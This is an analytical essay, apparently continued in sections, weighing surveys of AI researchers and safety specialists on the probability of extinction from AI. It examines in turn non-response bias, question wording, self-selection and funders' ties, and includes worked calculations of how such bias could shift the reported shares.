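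Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The safety researchers in his sample make this hard to judge. Most of them came from a fellowship in AI safety, so they knew the ideas and had chosen to work on the danger. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also scored two points higher for familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, this small group would produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

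Field also tested whether reading about the danger changes minds. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. He randomly assigned them a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the more dramatic warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article.

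The warnings had less effect than one might expect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism. But reading a passage for less than five minutes doesn't make someone familiar with a field of research. The experiment was also small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage.

AI Impacts has evidence from a much larger sample that familiarity isn't necessary for concern. According to its FAQ, respondents in 2023 who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall, 5 per cent. They may have reached that figure by quite different reasoning, or chosen a low number for a question they had hardly considered.

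### Why few researchers name extinction first

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers that was about 50 per cent larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Portfolio, evidently describing the same survey, reports that only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their primary concern in an open question. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction.

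This need not conflict with the finding that 51 per cent of AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher may think that AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation at some point and will certainly flood the next election with fake videos. If asked for her main concern, she may well name the videos.

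The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns in a similar way. In 2024, they judged how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information such as deepfakes deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the shares were 46 and 43 per cent. The 3 per cent figure counts only people who named extinction as their primary concern, so it leaves out those who consider it a substantial concern but rank another danger first.

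Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, whereas AI Impacts mentions extinction and asks for a number. When Cybernews gave its 103 respondents a list of dangers in October 2026, 20.4 per cent picked misalignment as the biggest risk of the next ten years, Playtech reports. That is far more than 3 per cent, but misalignment need not lead to extinction, and the events of 2026 may have changed people's minds. Misuse by people was the most common choice, at 37.9 per cent, followed by structural effects such as the concentration of power, at 28.2 per cent.

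It may also be unclear whether some answers describe an existential risk. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as one. A researcher who answers an open question with "authoritarian governments" might mean such a regime or ordinary surveillance.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, argues in her FAQ that O'Donovan and colleagues used weaker methods. Only 4 per cent of the people they contacted responded, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023, and they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is defending a rival survey, and a low response rate doesn't show which way the results might be biased. But their 3 per cent figure would not contradict her figures even if they had surveyed every AI researcher.

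The 3 per cent figure is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking about AI, but it does little to show that they dismiss the risk.

### What researchers want done

Researchers agree more about safety research than about the danger. Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of respondents in 2024 wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Grace and colleagues report that the share was 49 per cent in 2016, 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023.

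AI Impacts defines safety research as any AI research that aims mainly to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities. This includes work on misinformation and discrimination as well as extinction, so some of the 72 per cent may have no interest in the argument about runaway AI. Respondents were also asked to compare with current priorities, so someone who wanted more safety research in 2016 and has since seen it expand could now answer "about the same" without changing her view of the risk.

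Respondents were evenly divided over how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster rate, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. In 2023, 39 per cent had chosen faster and 35 per cent slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent between the two years.

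Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously might still prefer faster progress, because they expect AI to cure diseases or think a 5 per cent risk is worth taking. Preferences about speed may also depend on beliefs about control. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI averaged 1.8.

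Respondents to the AI Impacts question had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they could ignore the worry that a cautious country or company would fall behind a reckless one. Someone who prefers slower AI progress everywhere might still oppose a law that slowed only her own country, so the answers don't measure support for particular policies.

The Cybernews survey asked more directly how development of the most advanced systems should proceed. According to Playtech, 39.2 per cent of respondents said it should slow down and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, a combined majority of 54.9 per cent. Another 25.5 per cent favoured the current pace. The Cybernews sample is weak evidence that opinion hardened between 2024 and 2026.

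Most of the Cybernews respondents who wanted a slowdown or a pause cannot have been expecting disaster. Only 9.7 per cent of all respondents expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, while 48.5 per cent expected a fairly good or very good one. The 9.7 per cent is a share of people, so it is only by coincidence close to AI Impacts' median estimate of 10 per cent.

### Fear of AI and confidence in current methods

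AI Impacts asks about "future AI advances" without specifying the methods that produce them. A researcher can fear AI and still think that AGI needs a fundamental new idea, so a higher estimate of the danger does not mean more support for the incremental-engineering claim.

Some researchers do think the risk depends on the methods used. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained about people who assume the warnings are only about language models.

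In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 27 per cent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. So at least 50 per cent thought concern was warranted without agreeing that existing paradigms are enough. Because Field asked about "paradigms", the 27 per cent figure bears more directly on the broad reading of "continued engineering" than the AAAI question about scaling up does.

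However, agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a weak commitment. Since 43 per cent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

Between 4 and 27 per cent of Field's respondents were both concerned and confident in existing paradigms. Safety researchers were the most concerned and also the most confident in existing paradigms, with an average agreement of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 among academics and 2.29 in industry. If concern and confidence also go together within the larger academic and industry groups, the true share is probably closer to 27 per cent than to 4.

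## Do the answers depend on which experts are asked?

People who work on the risks of AI tend to think catastrophe is more likely than AI researchers in general do. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25 per cent among 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who attended a summit in 2026, and 10 per cent among the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024. Part of the gap may come from differences between the questions. The rest may come from what safety specialists know, or from people who already worry about AI being more likely to enter the field.

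### Safety leaders, risk specialists and Nordic researchers

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 let them publish their answers. Estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a mean of 34 per cent, and nine people gave 70 per cent or more. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033.

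Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so most sceptics were not on the guest list. Critics also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas. One organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about extinction.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of a larger group of specialists. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025. Each needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore included policy advisers who have never trained a neural network, and it excluded most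 of the machine-learning authors whom AI Impacts contacts.

The team invited 826 experts, either directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 panellists evidently came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Panellists also estimated the severity only of risks in their own areas of expertise, where they may be most concerned.

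The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The figure for misaligned AI was about 17 per cent, falling to 9 per cent if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. These probabilities can't be added up, because one disaster could count under several headings.

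Nordic researchers disagreed more openly. In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause "the downfall of humanity". According to *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary on the Swedish news site Omni, the highest estimates were between 60 and 80 per cent and came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers university in Gothenburg. Some respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while others said that people know far too little to estimate the risk.

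Omni doesn't explain how the newspaper chose the 50, so the survey shows only that Nordic experts are divided. Some respondents declined to give an estimate, and a survey that reports only a median probability leaves such people out or records a number they don't believe in.

Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist and professor at Linköping University, is one of the Swedish sceptics. In DagensPS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, he calls the threat to humanity "low" but says nobody can rule it out. He doesn't expect AI to keep improving as fast as it has, though he worries about unpredictable models and wants outside experts to evaluate them.

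A "low" probability could mean one in a million or one in twenty. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His probability and Heintz's might differ by only a few percentage points, even though the two sound far apart.

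### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The surveys asked about different disasters, with different deadlines:

| Respondents | Outcome | Cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general version | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | None |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 |
| Delphi panel | For example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Each of 24 AI risks | 2030 |
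| Svenska Dagbladet | Extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of control over the future | Advanced AI | 2050 |

The Delphi figures provide almost no information about extinction, because a cyberattack that cost businesses $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. A panellist could expect several such events by 2030 and still be sure that humanity will survive them all.

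The summit's question is much closer to the one from AI Impacts. The summit asked about every cause, including wars and pandemics unrelated to AI, which should raise the estimates, but its 2100 deadline should lower them. Neither effect is likely to be large, because summit attendees probably attribute most of the total risk to AI, and a hundred-year deadline didn't change the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. So safety leaders are probably more worried than conference authors, by roughly the 15 points between the medians.

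The attendees still had different outcomes in mind when they answered. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The dates also differ because they refer to different milestones. The summit defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. AI Impacts' date of 2098 is for automating every occupation, so part of the 65-year gap between it and the summit's 2033 comes from the definitions. HLMI, which AI Impacts' respondents expected by 2042, is also a stricter standard than the summit's, so even the nine-year gap between 2033 and 2042 may overstate the disagreement.

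Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected timing accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how much danger they saw.

The widest survey suggests the opposite. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 people. This is evidently O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, whose 3 per cent figure counts people's main concerns and so can't be compared with the summit's 25 per cent.

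### Public warnings from company staff

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown so that companies can develop AI more safely, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* A copy of the public list of signatories, made on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division.

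This is enough to show that some serious researchers want a slowdown, but not how many. If a company had 5,000 employees, 533 signatures would mean that about 11 per cent were willing to sign. The share who agreed with the letter could be anywhere from 11 to 100 per cent, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or not read it. Some evidently saw a risk in signing, since 267 of the signatories withheld their names. Others may have felt pressure to sign because senior colleagues already had.

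Someone can also sign without believing that incremental engineering will lead to runaway AI. An employee might want a slowdown because they worry about cyberattacks or unemployment, and still think runaway AI is fantasy.

The warnings in September were more specific about extinction. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, the L.A. Times reports. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

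Coxon was describing his colleagues, whom he knew far better than any outsider did. But the language researchers who guessed their own field's opinions in 2022 were badly wrong, and a safety-minded employee probably talks most to others who share his worries. The "could" in his sentence also fits almost any probability above zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or far more. Those odds came from researchers who had chosen to give a number in public.

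Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that autumn. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania reported on them. Palisade admits the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it already had a view when it chose whom to approach.

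Interviews like these are more useful for showing how researchers reason. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work there directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men take the danger seriously, so a count of the worried people still at a company would miss some who left because they were worried.

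Some critics suspect that company staff talk about extinction to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. The suspicion is less persuasive in the case of Coxon, who criticized his employers when he left.

### Better information or self-selection

One explanation for why insiders are more alarmed is that they know more. They use new models before the public does and see results that their employers never release. For example, some of Anthropic's staff can presumably check METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which outsiders can't do.

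This advantage covers only some parts of the incremental-engineering claim. An employee who watches a model complete a month of research learns something about whether current methods are enough, and perhaps about whether progress will run away. But she learns little about whether governments would react in time or whether people could shut down a dangerous system worldwide. An expert on regulation or infrastructure may know more about those questions than she does.

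The other explanation is self-selection. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 young researchers fear a catastrophe. If 40 per cent of them go into safety research, but only 10 per cent of the other 800 do, the field gains 80 worried researchers and 80 who aren't worried. Half of the new safety researchers will then be worried, compared with a fifth of the original group, even though nobody has learned anything.

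*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with safety researchers, many of whom expected human-level AI to come from scaled-up versions of current models. But everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and the write-up warns readers not to treat the interviews as a systematic survey.

Self-selection makes agreement within a safety team weaker evidence than it seems, since the members may all have joined because they found the same arguments convincing. They may still be right, and some may, before joining, have examined those arguments more carefully than their classmates did.

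The existing evidence doesn't consistently show that people who work closer to the technology are more alarmed. The three mathematicians at Chalmers gave higher estimates than Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent, though they work at a university. In Field's survey, people in industry were no more confident in existing paradigms than academics were. However, only about 18 of his respondents worked in industry, and few of them may have been at a leading AI company. In the 25 interviews about automating AI research, by contrast, company researchers saw fewer fundamental obstacles than academics did.

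People who change their minds are more informative than people who have always been worried. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was about to join OpenAI's non-profit safety team, so the new job can't have caused the change. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, though, and people who become less worried have less reason to announce it.

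A better test would ask researchers for their estimates when they apply to a company and again a year after they start. If recruits were already more worried than their peers when they applied, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap. If their estimates rose only after they arrived, selection at hiring couldn't explain the rise. But they might have adopted their new colleagues' opinions without seeing new evidence, so the test would also need to compare people within companies. Engineers and safety researchers who use the same unreleased models have similar information, so if only the safety researchers were alarmed, access to the models would be a poor explanation.

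An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. A company could recruit outside researchers, give a random half of them access to its unreleased models and internal results, and ask everyone for estimates before and after. Because access would be random, self-selection couldn't explain any difference that emerged between the halves.

### Why conference surveys miss company staff

AI Impacts invites only researchers who published at its chosen venues in a given year. The Information reported in June 2026 that the leading companies have moved to publish less research, so their staff are probably underrepresented in such surveys, and increasingly so. The AAAI survey didn't rely on conference papers, but only 19 per cent of its respondents worked mainly in corporate research, a category much broader than the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

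The effect on the overall result may still be small. Suppose a field has 9,000 academics, of whom 10 per cent accept the incremental-engineering claim, and 1,000 company researchers, of whom 50 per cent do. The true share is 14 per cent. If 40 per cent of the academics but only 10 per cent of the company researchers publish at the surveyed conferences in a year, a survey will reach 3,600 academics and 100 company researchers, and find that 11 per cent accept the claim. The result is only three points too low, even though the survey misses nine-tenths of the company researchers, because they make up just a tenth of the field.

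The gap matters little for learning what AI researchers as a whole believe, but it matters a great deal to readers who think the people building the most advanced systems are the ones worth asking. A hundred of those people among 3,700 respondents would give only a rough idea of the group's opinions.

Conference surveys can lose sceptics too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

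A survey of the companies' own staff could fill part of the gap. AIWI, a group that studies how employees of AI companies raise concerns, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer one anonymously, and plans to publish a report. It intends to use its recruitment process to verify that respondents work at these companies. But the survey asks about concerns and how companies manage risk, and employees with concerns have the most reason to reply. Estimating how common a belief is would require a random sample from each company's full staff list and answers from most of the people chosen.

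## Do non-response and question wording distort the results?

Non-response and question wording probably both distort the results somewhat, but neither is likely to account for most of the concern that researchers report. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 26 per cent. The effects of wording are harder to estimate because any question about extinction has to mention it.

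### How much a low response rate matters

AI Impacts' surveys had response rates of 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, and about 10 per cent in 2024, according to SMARTmania. A low response rate allows a large non-response bias but doesn't create one by itself. If the people who replied in 2024 were a random tenth of those invited, their answers would be as good as any random sample of that size. But without any assumption about the nine-tenths who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent.

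Such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent and the expected rate for surveys sent to over 20,000 people was around 10 per cent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) recruited researchers from the same six venues as AI Impacts, and only 6.2 per cent of those who received the invitation ended up in the sample. But a normal rate can still be too low. A critic with the username "lilly" pointed out in the comments on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 per cent.

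Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which included an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The audience also differed from AI researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later, but people who attend an event about existential risk are more likely to take it seriously.

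### Grace's defence

Grace's first reply to such worries, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that most people invited had no way of knowing that the survey covered extinction, because the invitation didn't mention risk. It did name some of the organisers and link to earlier rounds, which had attracted a lot of publicity, but Grace doubts that this mattered much. In 2022 she tried invitations with different institutions and logos, and the response rate hardly varied, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

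People could also see the first few questions before deciding whether to answer. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. If none of them would have given extinction a 10 per cent chance, counting them would lower the share who did on the general version of the question from 47 to 40 per cent.

About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace argues that if the subject put many researchers off, more of them would have quit when they came to it. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since anyone who has started a 15-minute survey for $50 has a good reason to finish. The completion rate was also lower in 2022, at 73 per cent.

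To see who was missing, the team looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't. Women were 66 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey under-represents them, although industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5 per cent.

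People in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those from North America and Europe, so the lower response rate in Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming. These comparisons can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

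Grace's best evidence on that question is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because of an interest in the subject. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 per cent, so a surplus of interested people would raise the overall estimates, but it can't explain why the median was as high as 5 per cent.

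Members of the AI safety community are probably over-represented, as Grace accepts. She estimates their number from the 10.3 per cent of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the subject, a group that should include nearly all of them. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. Even if they included everyone who had thought "a great deal" about the subject, leaving that group out would lower the share only to 41 per cent.

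Nearly all these checks are from 2023. AI Impacts published the FAQ in October 2025, about 11 months before the results of the 2024 round, and it includes only two small pieces of evidence from that round. First, four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Second, only 12 people used a link to explain why they were declining, and two of them said it was partly because they disliked the likely consequences of such research, such as calls to slow AI down. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common that motive was.

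The lack of published checks matters because the response rate fell by about a third between the two rounds, while the share of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance rose from 46.5 to 51 per cent. Even with no change in opinion, the share would have risen by the same amount if worried researchers' likelihood of replying had increased by a fifth relative to everyone else's.

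### The size of a possible bias

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, and 260 of them are worried, meaning they give catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance. If 52 of the worried researchers and 49 of the other 740 reply, the response rate is about 10 per cent. The published result is that 51 per cent of respondents are worried, but only 26 per cent of the researchers invited are.

In general, if s is the share of respondents who are worried, and worried researchers are r times as likely to reply as the others, the true share p is

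p = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

For r = 3 and s = 0.51, this gives 0.51 / (0.51 + 3 × 0.49), or about 0.26. Other values of r give these results:

| Likelihood that worried researchers reply, relative to others | True share if the survey finds 51% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Five times as likely | 17% |

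Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, made a similar calculation in reply to lilly. Starting from a reported share of 40 per cent, he estimated that a threefold difference in response rates would mean a true share of about 20 per cent (the formula gives 18). He thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation was about progress in AI and the largest demographic differences were only about 1.5-fold. A 1.5-fold difference could mean a true share of 30 or 50 per cent, depending on its direction.

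Christiano's estimate is a sensible guess, but demographic differences are an imperfect guide to non-response bias. Whether people want to answer questions about the future of AI may depend more on their opinions about it than on their sex or employer. Lilly's evidence for a larger bias was also weak, since it came from conversations with two computer science professors about what their colleagues thought.

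Non-response bias could therefore produce a slim majority among respondents even if only a third or a quarter of all researchers are worried. Concern is much less likely to be rare. For the true share to be 10 per cent, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as the others.

The best way to find out whether non-response distorts the results would be to recontact a random sample of the people who didn't reply and persuade most of them to answer. If the original response rate was 10 per cent, and 51 per cent of the original respondents and 30 per cent of the follow-up sample were worried, the estimate for the whole field would be 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 30, or about 32 per cent. Even a small follow-up would be valuable, because it would represent the nine-tenths of the field that didn't reply.

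Lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more, such as $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". But in her later FAQ, she lists paying some respondents much more as one way to measure the bias.

### Whether asking about extinction promotes the idea

Some researchers AI Impacts contacted object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, argues in Scientific American that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace replies that the public needs to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

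Her reply is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't show that the question has no influence on the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues ask researchers an open question about their main concern, very few name extinction, so many of those who give AI Impacts a probability would not have raised the subject themselves. But respondents can answer zero, and people can have an opinion about something they wouldn't have mentioned.

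AI Impacts' data could provide a partial test. In 2023, about half the respondents, chosen at random, rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The team has released the anonymised answers, so other researchers could check whether this half gave lower probabilities of extinction than the rest. A large difference would suggest many respondents made up their estimates on the spot.

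Dietterich also objects that some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the answers are easy to misreport. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it does, her overall probability of that disaster is 5 per cent. A journalist who leaves out the assumption would report it as 10 per cent. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't assume HLMI, so this objection doesn't apply to the 51 per cent.

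Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complains that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Vague wording makes the answers hard to interpret, but it doesn't seem to have inflated them. In 2023, the version of the question that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, had a higher median answer than the version that didn't.

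Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticises the choice of venues from which AI Impacts recruits. It leaves out the two leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there may care more about present harms such as discrimination, so including them might well lower the estimates. She also suspects that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations, as she ignored hers. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee. However, 59 per cent of those who did respond gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

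### What people mean by "5 per cent"

Some researchers may answer "5 per cent" without calculating it. JoshuaBlake, a commenter on Grace's forum post, guessed that many people put 5 per cent to mean "small chance, don't know", so he treated the published median as an upper limit on what researchers believe.

A 2023 experiment suggests that the numbers could be wrong by far more than that. As Grace and colleagues recount, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. If AI researchers reacted similarly, a median of 5 per cent could become something like one in 20 million.

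Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would:

- Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would naturally put 0 or 1 per cent, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10 per cent, 50 per cent or more. It would be strange if all of these were sincere while the 5s stood for almost nothing.
- People who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. If reflection revealed that the true chance was tiny, their numbers should have been lower.
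- She knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are the more accurate ones.

The first two points are persuasive against the idea that "5 per cent" means one in a million. They are less persuasive against JoshuaBlake's suggestion, because a person who thinks "small chance, don't know" may have no number in mind. The third point is ambiguous, because worry may have led those people to think about the subject. Researchers have more mathematical training than the graduates in the experiment, but that doesn't answer JoshuaBlake's suggestion either, because a person can be good at mathematics and still have no basis for choosing between one in twenty and one in a thousand.

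The share of people who give at least 10 per cent is more reliable than the median here. If everyone who answered 5 per cent in 2023 really meant 0.1 per cent, the median would fall below 5 per cent, but the share giving at least 10 per cent would still be 47 per cent. That share would fall only if people also used "10 per cent" loosely, as some probably do.

AI Impacts could measure the effect of question wording by giving a random half of its next sample the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. If the two halves gave similar answers, wording would be much less of a concern. If their answers differed by a factor of thousands, neither set would be much use for deciding how much to spend on precautions.

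### The organisers' ties and funding

The people who run the AI Impacts survey are not neutral about AI risk. The AI Impacts website promotes blog posts with titles such as "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and it has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied its campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI resent the movement's influence over the field's priorities.

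Grace told the magazine that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against AI causing extinction. She adds in the FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. This is only partly reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders already think the danger deserves attention. Researchers who share that opinion could design a survey around it without being pressured.

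The 2023 survey had good safeguards against tampering with the answers. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, kept most questions the same as in 2016, and released its data, and a peer-reviewed journal published the results. The organisers' interests are more likely to have affected the questions than the answers. Grace and colleagues report answers to four questions about extinction or comparably bad outcomes, but none to a question about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. A group mainly interested in whether the field is on the right track would have made different choices.

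Who chooses to enter the field also affects every survey of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, so the field may overrepresent optimists about AI's potential. That isn't a problem if the aim is to learn what AI researchers think, but it is a source of error when someone uses their opinions as evidence that the incremental-engineering claim is true.

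### How similar beliefs produce opposite headlines

A dispute in 2016 shows how much a survey's conclusions can depend on the answer options and how the answers are summarized. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled AAAI fellows, senior members of the field, on when they thought superintelligence would arrive. They could choose the next 10 years, the next 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, or never. Most chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni combined them with those who had said "never", described superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the result under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

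Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked experts how good or bad the outcome would be. Dafoe and Russell weren't neutral either. Dafoe co-authored the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and Russell wrote the argument about goals that AI Impacts presents to its respondents.

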